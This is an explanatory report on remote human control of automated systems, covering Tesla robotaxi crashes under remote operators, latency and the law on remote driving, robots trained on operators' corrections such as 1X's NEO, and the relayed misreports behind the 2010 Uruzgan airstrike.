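American companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA. Tesla kept its written accounts of these crashes confidential until May 2026. Those accounts and later filings describe five crashes in which a remote operator was driving.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | People aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A kerb, then a metal fence | 8 mph | A safety monitor |
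| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph | A safety monitor |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Not stated |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph | No passengers |
| August 2026, Austin | A rubbish skip | 1 mph | No passengers |

In the first crash, the safety monitor, an employee riding in the car to supervise it, asked for help because the car wouldn't go forward. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up the kerb into the fence. The monitor had minor injuries but didn't go to hospital, according to WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

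In the second crash, the monitor wanted help with navigation. According to NHTSA's public copy of the filing, the operator took over once the car had stopped and then drove straight ahead. The car hit the barricade and nobody was hurt.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that neither car had passengers. Engadget reports that the monitors were behind the wheel, whereas WIRED reports that they were in the passenger seat. The difference matters because only a monitor in the driver's seat would have had a pedal to brake with before the car reached the fence.

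The Houston crash happened in May, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* reported it in July. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While the remote operator was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a stump. This was the first crash for which Tesla indicated a remote operator on the form.

*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (Lambert, 2026) describes the two August crashes. In Dallas, the car was stuck between a concrete mixer on its right and a parked SUV on its left, and it touched the SUV as the operator moved it forward. In Austin, an operator was driving down an alley between a utility pole and the skip. Tesla's account doesn't explain why that car needed a driver. None of the three later accounts identifies who asked for help, but the request may well have come from the software,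 because Tesla had begun removing its safety monitors in January.

No sixth case had appeared by 24 November, when Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted 43 Tesla robotaxi reports. Motorhead is a newsletter highly critical of Tesla, but its count of the remote-driving crashes matches Lambert's.

In February, Markey had asked every company to describe any crash that remote assistance had contributed to. Steakley's reply didn't mention the first two crashes, which had already happened. She also skipped his questions about latency and how often staff step in, saying that some answers would reveal trade secrets. Trade secrecy doesn't seem to explain why she left out a car hitting a fence.

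### Why five crashes don't give a crash rate

Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That is true, but it would be true of any company, because a takeover that ends well doesn't produce a crash report. If Tesla's staff had driven cars remotely 50 times, five crashes would mean one takeover in ten went wrong, which would be alarming. If they had done it 5,000 times, the rate would be one in a thousand, which might be acceptable for bumps at walking pace.

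Motorhead puts the distance covered by Tesla's cars without monitors at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, and three of the five crashes happened during that period. That makes roughly one remote-driving crash per 650,000 miles. This rate doesn't show how well the operators drive, because bad drivers who rarely took over could produce the same rate as good drivers who took over constantly.

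Comparing Tesla with its competitors is no more helpful. Motorhead found no crash under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, as one would expect, since their staff don't drive. This is some evidence that giving advice avoids this kind of accident, but advice can go wrong in other ways, as it did with the school bus in Austin.

The company also wrote these reports itself, and NHTSA warns in the notes to its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

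Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks companies hide how often staff step in because the number would show how limited their systems are. Tesla could refute her by publishing its number. A high number wouldn't necessarily mean a weak system, since a cautious company might call for help early and often, but nobody outside Tesla can currently tell whether its staff step in because the company is cautious or because its system is weak.

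### What the operator has to work out

Suppose an operator in Palo Alto gets a request from a car stuck like the one in Dallas, with a lorry close on one side and a parked car close on the other. She has not followed the drive, so she first sees the street in pictures on her screen.

Remote staff see the road with a delay. If the video takes 300 milliseconds to arrive, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second is about 40 centimetres further on than he appears, and a cyclist at 5 metres a second is a metre and a half further on. Markey's office also warned, in its questions to the companies, that what remote staff see and hear may be out of date by the time they use it.

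The operator also sees less than someone in the driver's seat, who can lean forward, look over a shoulder or get out and walk round the car. The operator depends on where the cameras point and how sharp their pictures are. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher on self-driving vehicles, told WIRED that the first two crashes raise questions about what operators can see, as well as about the delay.

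NHTSA had similar concerns about another Tesla feature, which lets owners move an empty car with a phone app. It investigated whether the delay lengthened the stopping distance and whether the app's fisheye view impaired the user's awareness of the car's surroundings. A fisheye lens shows a wide area but distorts it, so gaps near the edge of the picture are hard to judge, which is a serious drawback for someone trying to squeeze a car past an SUV.

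Then there is what she can't feel. A driver in the seat notices the car tilting, a tyre rubbing against a kerb or the slight resistance when the bumper touches something. On the slope in Houston, a driver in the car would have felt the grass and the tilt at once and might have stopped to look. (The stump was hidden, so they might also have hit it.)

Finally, the operator has to build situation awareness from nothing, as the supervisors of search robots did when they switched from the map to one robot's camera. She needs to know why the car stopped, which way its front wheels are pointing, what is behind it and whether the lorry is about to pull away. The reason for the stop may matter most, because if the software detected something she can't see, she could hit it by driving on.

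Tesla's requirement that the car be nearly stationary is a good one because it gives the operator time to look around before she touches anything, whereas someone taking over at speed has to look and steer at once. She may still be under pressure, though, if the car is blocking the street and drivers behind it are honking.

Taking over from a car's automation can be slow even for someone in the driver's seat, with no network delay. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people in a driving simulator take back control when there was no emergency. The fastest took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. At 30 mph, a car covers about 25 metres in the shorter time and 345 metres in the longer one.

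Those drivers had no urgent reason to hurry, so the longest times overstate how long drivers would take in an emergency. But they were already in the driver's seat with the road in front of them, and a remote operator who has just connected to the car would probably need longer to understand the scene.

### Latency and the 10 mph limit

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case latency, and his office published these one-way figures in milliseconds. A dash means the office's report has no figure.

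| Company | Average or typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to person, 80 from person to car | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Tesla | – | – |
| Waymo | 150 in the US, 250 overseas | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |

Markey's office regards the wide range as a sign of serious risk. That seems exaggerated for staff who only give advice. Waymo's overseas agents receive images a tenth of a second later than its American agents, but an agent takes seconds to read and answer a question, while the car keeps monitoring the road. The office acknowledges that no research has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous.

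A tenth of a second matters much more to someone who is steering. Aurora's silence is therefore less worrying than Tesla's, because Aurora's trucks can't be driven remotely.

Since Tesla has published no figures, the following example borrows Motional's. A child steps out in front of a car that someone is driving remotely. The picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, who takes 1 second to react. The command to brake takes another 0.08 seconds to reach the car:

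0.3 + 1 + 0.08 = 1.38 seconds

At 10 mph (4.47 metres a second), the car travels 6.2 metres before it begins to brake, and at 30 mph it travels 18.5 metres.

If the car then brakes fairly hard, slowing by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 2 metres to stop from 10 mph and another 18 from 30 mph, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The total stopping distances are about 8 metres and 36.5 metres. An operator limited to 10 mph can stop for a stationary child three car lengths away, while one driving at 30 mph would hit her.

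Most of the 1.38 seconds is human reaction time, which a driver in the car would need too. The network adds only 0.38 seconds, during which the car travels 1.7 metres at 10 mph or 5.1 metres at 30 mph. The example is also a favourable case, because the operator is already watching the right part of the screen and understands what she sees. If she needs 3 seconds to react instead of 1, the car travels 15 metres at 10 mph before it brakes, or 45 metres at 30 mph.

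All these delays are less dangerous in a slow car, which also does less damage when it hits something. At 10 mph, a car has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph. This is a good reason for the limit, although a crash at 10 mph can still hurt someone, as the first crash hurt the monitor.

Some experimental evidence supports treating 300 milliseconds of latency as a warning level. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving?*, as evidence that this much latency can make remote driving dangerous. In the paper's simulator study, the 28 participants drove measurably worse at about 300 milliseconds. That result is weaker than the claim it is cited for, since people can drive somewhat worse without being dangerous, and they can compensate by slowing down. The study also doesn't establish that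 250 milliseconds is safe.

The speed limit doesn't explain why Tesla's cars hit things at walking pace or below. During a delay of 1.38 seconds, a car moves only 25 centimetres at 0.4 mph, the speed of the Dallas crash, and about 60 centimetres at 1 mph, the speed in the Austin alley. The delay could account for these collisions if the gaps were very small, but it seems at least as likely that the operators misjudged the gaps. If they did, slowing down further would hardly help, but better cameras might, or a sensor that stops the car just short of an obstacle.

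In the first two crashes the cars were moving at 8 and 9 mph, close to the maximum. In 1.38 seconds they would have covered about 5 and 5.5 metres, which is a long way for a car manoeuvring beside a kerb or a building site. Perhaps the limit should depend on the space available, with 10 mph for an empty road and much less near a fence.

Steakley doesn't explain what the car does if the connection fails mid-manoeuvre. Several other companies told Markey that their vehicles are designed to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over, when they can't communicate with remote staff in time. A Tesla that needs a remote driver is already somewhere its software can't get out of, so the best it could do is probably to stop where it is. That would be harmless in an alley but dangerous on a railway crossing.

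### Drivers and advisers in law

Under SAE J3016, a person who steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle from a distance is a remote driver, and a person who advises the driving system is a remote assistant. California's April 2026 rules also distinguish the two jobs. The distinction matters because a driver ordinarily has to watch the road and is responsible for careless driving, while an adviser can fairly be held responsible only for the advice.

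Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving spells out the adviser's duties. It requires a "technical supervisor" for each driverless vehicle, who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor is required to approve a manoeuvre only if the vehicle's data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger traffic. This rule is sensible because it gives the supervisor a legal reason to refuse when the data are poor. Remote driving comes under a separate regulation, which took effect on 1 December 2025 as a five-year trial and treats the person at the remote controls as the driver.

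Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two conditions for a vehicle to count as travelling autonomously. Equipment rather than a person must control it, and nobody may be monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A Tesla under remote control would fail the first condition, and a car with a safety monitor ready to brake would fail the second. A Waymo car waiting for an agent's answer would probably meet both, since the agent isn't watching in order to intervene.

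The Law Commission of England and Wales recommended in *Remote Driving* (2023), its advice to the British government, that remote drivers be liable for the same offences as people driving from inside the car, except for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection or faulty equipment. The company would be responsible for those.

That seems fair, but it works only if investigators can find out what the operator saw. In the fence crash, they would need to know whether the kerb was visible on the screen and how old the picture was when the operator turned left. Steakley writes that Tesla logs all remote actions. If the log held only the commands, investigators could tell that the operator steered into the fence, but not whether a careful person would have done the same.

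All five of Tesla's crashes happened in Texas, where the Transportation Code treats the owner of an engaged driving system as the vehicle's operator when judging whether it obeyed traffic law. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported all five to NHTSA with its system "verified engaged", although a person was driving. In two of them, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in the field for the driver, so the human driver appeared only in the written account. An entry on a federal form wouldn't decide a case in a Texas court, but while the written accounts were confidential, anyone relying on the rest of the form would have blamed the software for a crash that a person had caused.

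Tesla's employees in Palo Alto back up the Austin service, so someone in California may drive a car in Texas. If she hits a pedestrian, Texas would presumably apply its own traffic law, but its police couldn't question or breathalyse her at the roadside.

Markey's planned bill would set federal standards for latency, the location and qualifications of remote staff, and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules would be most useful if they covered every remote takeover, including those without a collision, and required the latency at the time to be recorded.

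## Home and workplace robots that learn from an operator's takeovers

An operator who takes over a robot can finish the task and also teach the robot to do it. Suppose a robot arm is fitting gears onto shafts, and one gear catches on the edge of its shaft. The operator moves the arm with a hand-held controller until the gear slides down, then lets the robot continue. A computer records the camera images and the operator's movements. Engineers later retrain the robot's software and give the correction extra weight, because it shows what to do in a situation the robot couldn't handle. If the training works, the next version needs the operator less often.

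The operator's employer wants the gears fitted today and a better robot next month. The same takeover usually serves both goals, but the best time for her to step in can differ between them.

### How much a correction counts

In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) developed a version of this cycle at the University of Texas at Austin. They first trained a robot arm on 30 to 80 human demonstrations of each task. The arm then worked while a person watched continuously and took over when it made a mistake or seemed about to. Meanwhile, the researchers trained the next version on everything recorded so far. They did this for three rounds.

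The researchers' method sorts the recordings into four kinds and changes how much each kind counts in training. The recorded shares in this example are invented, but the training shares follow the researchers' rule.

| Kind of recording | Share of the recordings | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Robot working alone | 80% | 40% | 0.5 |
| Robot just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
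| Human corrections | 5% | 50% | 10 |

The weight is the share of training divided by the share of the recordings, so each moment of correction here counts 20 times as much as a moment of ordinary robot work. The robot's actions just before a takeover get a weight of zero because they probably include the mistake. Liu and colleagues discarded the last 15 actions, or about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time.

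They tested the method on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a wrench on a hook, and two real ones, fitting gears and packing coffee pods. They report that the robot's success rate when working alone was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on the real arm than with the best existing methods. The real-world result is less certain, since they trained each method only once and tested it in 32 trials.

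Other tests also suggest that corrections are especially valuable. In simulation, the robot did best when corrections made up half the training, and worse with a larger or smaller share. Keeping only the 500 recorded attempts with the most human intervention worked at least as well as keeping thousands.

### Newer models need corrections for less of their training

Robot models now learn from their own attempts as well as from people. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A second model estimates how far the robot is from finishing, and the software uses these estimates to label each action as good or bad. The first model trains on both good and bad actions, with their labels, and then runs with the label set to "good".

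The software always labels human corrections as good. That makes sense only if the people correcting the robot know what they are doing, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts vary in quality. They also think corrections are better for fixing large mistakes than for making the robot faster.

The finished model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task the researchers measured except folding varied laundry. For assembling boxes, they collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human intervention in each of two rounds. They collected the two kinds of data separately, so these counts don't show how often the robot needed help. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they used no corrections in either round, and the success rate passed 90% after the first.

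*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) separates the contributions of demonstrations, corrections and practice more clearly, in an experiment with up to 96 two-armed robots. Robots trained on human demonstrations succeeded in 36.3% of trials on average across five tasks, including folding clothes and packing a phone into its box. Human corrections raised this to 81.0%. The robots then practised without new corrections and reached 97.3%.

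People operating the robots remotely averaged 80.6%, 16.7 percentage points below the final figure. Corrections therefore brought the robots to about the level of a human operator, and practice took them further. Practice could plausibly do this because the last stage copied only successful attempts, whereas a person's corrections include their habits and clumsiness. But the match with human operators is only an average over five tasks, and on phone charging the corrected robots were still clearly worse than people.

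Adding robots didn't always make corrections more effective. The gains levelled off on two tasks, and performance at assembling a stool eventually declined. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that people may not have been able to watch and correct so many robots, though the data had also changed in other ways. In the last stage nobody took over, but people still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and put the objects back.

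### NEO: the owner chooses the chore, a stranger may do it

The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot 168 centimetres tall, in October 2025. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, the first version can do only basic chores by itself. For anything harder, the owner can book a 1X employee in the United States to operate the robot through a virtual-reality headset.

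The owner is the strategic decision-maker, who picks the chore and the time and can mark rooms the robot may not enter. The employee is the real-time operator, but can't connect until the owner gives permission by voice or phone. In Baum and Laux's terms, the owner's consent is a gate. 1X also sets limits, and has initially blocked cooking. An owner with a headset can also operate the robot from anywhere in the world, and so hold both roles.

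BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that the employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and can hear what is going on. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while someone is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, but Smartmania points out that this doesn't hide letters on the table. Barring the robot from the bathroom keeps that room private but also means the robot can't clean it.

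The owner's consent doesn't cover everyone else in the house. A visitor may not know what the coloured lights mean, and a child can't really agree to a stranger watching. The owner could book sessions for when the house is empty, but then nobody would be there to step in if the robot knocked something over.

1X also uses the sessions to train NEO's software. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy the robot in 2026 provide data from their homes. Smartmania reports that sharing data is optional, while BGR says only that owners can opt out of certain kinds of collection and sharing.

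These sessions differ from the takeovers in Texas because the employee may do the whole chore. The recording then shows how a person loads a dishwasher, but not where the robot would have gone wrong. A company that wanted to record corrections would have to let the robot start and ask the employee to step in only when it failed. That would probably take longer, and the owner might reasonably object to waiting while the robot made mistakes.

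### What 1X has delivered, and who pays for a broken bowl

In July 2026, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that 1X's NEO robot was due in American homes at the end of the year, with people operating it at first. Smartmania reports that 1X's California factory has started production and that customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. Компьютерра's 25 October headline, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), announced that humanoid robots had finally reached people's homes, and the article described NEO as on sale but working under an operator in a headset. The article doesn't establish how many customers had one by then, or how much of the housework the operators were doing.

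An early demonstration for journalists suggests that buyers shouldn't expect much speed. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was operating it throughout, so better software alone may not fix this, and software that copied the same movements perfectly would be just as slow.

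If a 1X employee operating NEO drops a bowl, 1X would probably have to pay, because employers are generally liable for their employees' careless work. If NEO drops it while working alone, liability depends on whether the robot was defective or the owner gave it an unsuitable job. An owner who was operating it through a headset would have a weak claim against anyone else. The contract between 1X and the buyer could divide responsibility differently, within the limits of consumer law.

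A harder case would be one where an operator puts a bowl too near the edge of a shelf and disconnects, and the robot then bumps the shelf. Settling that fairly would require a record of who was in control at each moment and what they could see. The recordings made for training might provide it, but an owner who had refused to share data could then have less evidence for a claim.

### A construction robot that leaves the precise work to the machine

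Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, divide a drilling task between a worker and a two-armed robot. The worker chooses the spot and brings the drill near it. The robot then does the part that needs precision, lining up the drill and drilling the hole, and the worker withdraws the drill afterwards.

The worker can override the robot's plan by squeezing a grip button, but software still limits the robot's force, speed and position. An emergency stop overrides everything.

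The researchers tested the system on a laboratory model of a building façade with ten people who had never operated a robot in virtual reality, and compared three arrangements. The table gives the percentage of drilling attempts that succeeded, each based on 100 attempts. A dash means they didn't test that combination.

| Conditions | Person steers throughout | Person and robot share the task | Robot works alone |
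|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53 | 82 | 96 |
| Dim light | – | 80 | 75 |
| Half the target area hidden | – | 77 | 56 |
| Three quarters hidden | – | 73 | 33 |
| Other objects moving nearby | – | 74 | 42 |

The robot did best working alone when everything was where its software expected. Once the view became poor enough, shared control did better, because a person could work out where the target was and correct the robot. Part of this advantage may come from the chance to retry a step, which people had and the robot working alone did not.

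The novices did much worse when they steered the robot throughout, especially on tasks that required turning the arm around. They placed a bracket successfully in 4% of attempts, compared with 81% when the robot shared the work. When the robot took over the precise part of drilling, their average score on a workload questionnaire fell from 61.7 to 32.9 out of 100.

The drilling figures are less impressive than they look, because any measurable hole counted as a success if the drill didn't jam, trigger a safety stop or run out of time. In normal conditions, successful holes under shared control were on average 23 millimetres from the target, so a builder fitting a bracket would probably want a stricter test.

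Chen and colleagues gave this robot a fixed set of skills, and it doesn't learn from the worker's interventions, though they plan to use these as training data later. For now, the worker can step in as soon as something looks wrong, without considering whether letting the mistake continue would produce better training data.

### Whether to let a mistake develop

Suppose a household robot is carrying a wine glass and starts to tilt it. An operator whose job is to prevent damage should take over at once. An operator who is gathering data might wait to see whether the robot straightens the glass, or let it tilt further so that the correction covers a more difficult situation. Waiting may produce a better recording, but it risks breaking someone else's glass.

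There is some evidence that failures are useful for training. In the 96-robot project, the software took the last few seconds before each failure, searched successful attempts for similar moments, and trained more heavily on those. This would not have been possible if a person had prevented every failure. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the method gave 86.7% success, compared with 64.2% when the software ignored the failures and drew on successful attempts at random.

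*RePO-VLA* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which researchers deliberately cause slips and displaced objects, then record people correcting them. This produces more examples of recovery than waiting for serious failures in ordinary operation. It also lets the researchers choose where the failures happen, so they can occur in a laboratory rather than a customer's kitchen.

These results show that failures and recoveries are useful, but they don't compare operators who stepped in early with operators who waited. Waiting could make the training worse, because Liu and colleagues' method discards only the last two seconds before a takeover. If an operator lets a mistake run for five seconds, the first three stay in the training data as ordinary robot work, and the robot may learn to repeat the mistake.

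Stepping in too early is also a problem, because the method would discard two seconds of good work and nobody would find out whether the robot could have recovered. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel simulation, experienced people waited longer than novices and gave more useful help, so waiting doesn't always mean that someone is putting data first.

When an operator should take over depends on how much harm a mistake could do. An operator can let a robot crumple a towel, because someone can fold it again. If there is hot water, glass or a person nearby, the operator should put preventing harm first, even if that ruins the recording. A company that wants its operators to wait before taking over should tell the robot's owner, who would otherwise be taking a risk they never agreed to.

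### What a falling takeover rate can show

Liu and colleagues measured human workload as the share of recorded actions that came from a person. This share fell over the three rounds on all four tasks. In the nut task, people also took over less often and for shorter periods. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the robot had improved and that people trusted it more, but trust can grow faster than the robot improves.

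Takeovers can become less frequent because the robot makes fewer mistakes or because the operator catches fewer of them. In an invented example, a robot makes 20 mistakes an hour and its operator catches 90% of them, so the operator takes over 18 times and misses 2 mistakes. A month later, the operator takes over only 9 times an hour. The robot may now make 10 mistakes an hour, of which the operator still catches 90% and misses 1. Or it may still make 20, of which a bored operator catches 45% and misses 11.

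To tell these apart, someone has to count the missed mistakes or test the robot without help. Liu and colleagues tested it alone, and its success rate rose as the takeovers fell. They also report that the person and robot together completed every task, so any mistakes the operator missed can't have caused a task to fail. This is good evidence that the robot improved, but it comes from only one operator per task, and another person might have stepped in at different times.

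An operator who rarely takes over can also still have a lot to do. The operator in Texas had to watch continuously even when the robot needed no help, and Liu and colleagues call their own measure of workload simplistic. Chen and colleagues found through a questionnaire that sharing the task felt easier, but they didn't count how often workers had to override the robot.

The number of booked sessions would be an even poorer measure of NEO's ability. An owner might stop booking because the robot has learned to do the laundry, or because they don't want a stranger looking around the bedroom. Waymo keeps its cars' request rate secret. If 1X published a falling number of sessions, it would also need to publish NEO's results on unaided chores to show that the robot had improved.

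## Lethal force by remote control: the Uruzgan airstrike and the Dallas police robot

In February 2010, American helicopters attacked a convoy of Afghan civilians that a drone crew had been following on video for more than three hours. In July 2016, police in Dallas used a remotely operated robot to kill a gunman. People made every decision in both cases, so any failure of control occurred among the people involved.

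### Who was watching the convoy

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a 12-man US Special Forces team landed above the village of Khod, in the Afghan province of Uruzgan, with about 50 Afghan soldiers and police. They had come to search for a bomb factory but were under orders not to start until 6:15 a.m. While they waited, they picked up radio messages calling Taliban fighters together. At 4:54, the crew of an American gunship overhead spotted three vehicles five or six kilometres to the north.

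In *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) and its sequel, *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs what followed. He draws on the transcripts and interviews in the file of Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military investigation.

| Role | Place | Job | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone pilot | Nevada | Flew the Predator drone and spoke to the ground team by radio | The best available video |
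| Sensor operator | Nevada | Aimed and focused the drone's cameras | The same video |
| Mission intelligence coordinator | Nevada | Exchanged typed messages with the analysts | The same video |
| Video analysts, or "screeners" | Florida | Identified people and weapons | Poorer video and typed messages |
| Ground force commander | Khod | Decided whether to attack | Radio reports and intercepted Taliban messages |
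| Air controller | Khod | Relayed messages between the commander and the aircraft | The same reports |
| Helicopter crews | Flying from Tarin Kowt | Fired on the vehicles | Radio reports and their own view on arrival |
| Command post | Kandahar | Supported and supervised the ground commander | Video and typed messages |

The drone's real-time operators were the pilot, who flew it, and the sensor operator, who did the looking, a division much like a rescue crew's. The strategic decision-maker was the ground commander, an army captain on his third tour of Afghanistan. The drone had only one missile left, so he asked for helicopters to attack the vehicles. This meant that the helicopter crews would fire on the convoy instead of the people who had watched it for hours.

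The captain couldn't see the video because he had left his portable receiver behind, partly because it was impractical on this mission and partly because he was relying on analysts with a large screen. The drone crew didn't know this, so the pilot didn't realize how much depended on his choice of words. Anything the analysts noticed had to pass through the coordinator, the pilot and the air controller before it reached the captain.

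The video was poor even in Nevada. At night, the infrared camera showed people as warm shapes. The sensor operator could zoom in on one vehicle or show all three from further away. He mostly followed the pickup at the front, which carried only men. The women and children were in the other two vehicles. A second pilot who joined the crew as safety observer told McHale that watching the video was like looking through a soda straw.

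### How the descriptions changed

The ground team had begun to think of the vehicles as a target before the drone crew saw them. At 5:03 the air controller said he was "pretty sure" that the rules of engagement would allow a strike. The drone crew found the first vehicle on camera at 5:09. Three minutes later the controller said they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone with them, though he soon conceded that the rules didn't yet allow a strike, because the vehicles were too far away and nobody had definitely seen a weapon.

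At 5:36 the analysts typed that at least one child was standing near one of the vehicles, and at 5:38 they reported two. The sensor operator didn't believe it. "Why didn't he say possible child?" the pilot complained, and then told the air controller that the analysts had seen "two possible children". An intelligence officer who read the typed messages aloud for the investigation maintained that the sightings had always been "possible", but none of the messages he read contained the word.

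At 5:41 the crew saw what looked like a scuffle in the back of the pickup. Without consulting the analysts, the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields".

The analysts made mistakes too. After 7:30 they counted 21 men of military age, two possible children and no women, and the pilot passed this on. The air controller asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, again without asking the analysts, and the pilot said "early teens". The analysts agreed, then revised their count to a single adolescent. The air controller answered that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. Over about two hours, the description had changed from two children to one adolescent seen as a potential fighter.

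The reports of weapons grew in the same way. The pilot later estimated that the crew had seen about 30 weapons, but McHale found that they had positively identified only three in more than three and a half hours. Rifles were common in the area, and so few among so many men could have suggested that they were not an attacking force.

Shortly before 7:00, two fighter jets that the captain hadn't wanted flew over, and the vehicles turned west. They might have been leaving, or circling round to flank his team. At 7:10 the chief analyst wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area. When the coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell, she wrote that the vehicles were too far from the American team to be flanking it. Nobody passed her opinion to the captain.

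The pilot told the air controller, truthfully, that he couldn't yet tell which it was. He later defended this to McHale's team as "the most conservative call", meaning the safest for the soldiers on the ground. One of the investigators, a former brigade commander, took "conservative" to mean not firing. Both meanings are reasonable, but a crew that takes caution to mean only protecting its own side tends to leave out evidence that the people on the screen are harmless.

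The request for helicopters also changed as it was passed along. The captain had asked for aircraft in case of a fight, but the helicopter base received a call to help troops who were already fighting. As the helicopters set off, their commander repeated a report of 35 to 50 Taliban and vehicles with heavy weapons, although the drone crew had found no heavy weapons.

Information gets lost when people relay it, even when everyone is trying to be fair. If three people each pass on an awkward detail nine times out of ten, it gets through 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Such losses would be as likely to make a convoy seem harmless as dangerous, but most of the changes that night made it seem more dangerous.

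### The legal advice that didn't reach the captain

The Special Forces command post at Kandahar was better placed than the captain to question the attack, because its staff could see the video, the typed messages and a map. But its three senior officers were asleep for most of the night. The officer on duty had been in the job for three weeks, and he did not wake any of them as the situation grew more serious.

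His replacement took over at 7:35, noticed that the vehicles were now moving away from the village, and sent for the unit's lawyer. Captain Brad Cowan arrived shortly after 8:00 and asked how far the vehicles were from the American team. The answer was 12.8 kilometres, more than twice the distance at which the gunship had found them. Cowan advised that there were insufficient grounds for a strike, because he saw no hostile act or hostile intent in the video and the likely presence of children worried him. He suggested a show of force instead. (His reasoning wasn't entirely consistent, since he also told investigators that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat throughout.)

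At 8:20 Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the next higher headquarters, called to press for a strike. He believed the vehicles were closing in on Khod, but he had not looked at a map. When an investigator later showed him the direction marker on the video, he admitted he had missed it.

The commander at Kandahar, Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, had just woken up. He listened to Benton and then to his own staff, and relaxed when he learned how far away the vehicles were. Another unit offered helicopters that could force the vehicles to stop so that soldiers could search them. Petit's staff agreed to this plan. A search would very probably have shown that the passengers were civilians.

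The captain in Khod knew nothing about it. He had intercepted more Taliban messages and heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an imminent attack. He now thought the vehicles were completing an encirclement and could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. They were 12.8 kilometres away, so even in a straight line they would have had to average 38 kilometres an hour to arrive in 20 minutes. Earlier that morning they had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour on the mountain tracks. The officer leading the helicopters later estimated that the journey would have taken two hours or more.

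The ground team cleared the helicopters to attack at 8:43. The helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the convoy, CTV News reports. The convoy was then about 15 kilometres from Khod, according to one of McHale's investigators.

The captain said he had told Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to approve the attack. The day officer there insisted that they would have stopped it if he had. The available record of the captain's reports ends at 6:50, so the investigators couldn't establish which account was right.

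The staff in Kandahar could have reached the captain only by typing a message to the drone crew, who would have radioed the air controller, who would have asked the captain to switch on his satellite phone. The staff also saw no need to hurry, because they assumed the helicopters were there to defend the village.

### The dead and the reprimands

Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian (Geographical Imaginations, *Under Afghan Skies (1)*), but the number of dead is disputed. The official announcement, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Swanson, who writes for the campaign group World Beyond War, attributes the figure of 23 to survivors and a figure of 15 or 16 to the US military. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, uses both "as many as 23" and "at least sixteen". The official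 "up to 23" is consistent with either count.

McHale faulted the drone crew in Nevada for reporting inaccurately and for ignoring or playing down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He faulted the command posts in Afghanistan for failing to give the captain the evidence and analysis showing that the convoy wasn't a threat. According to Gregory, McHale also considered the captain overburdened, because he was directing a search and judging the distant convoy with little help from either headquarters.

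General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. The official announcement calls the reprimands administrative, but a reprimand usually ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

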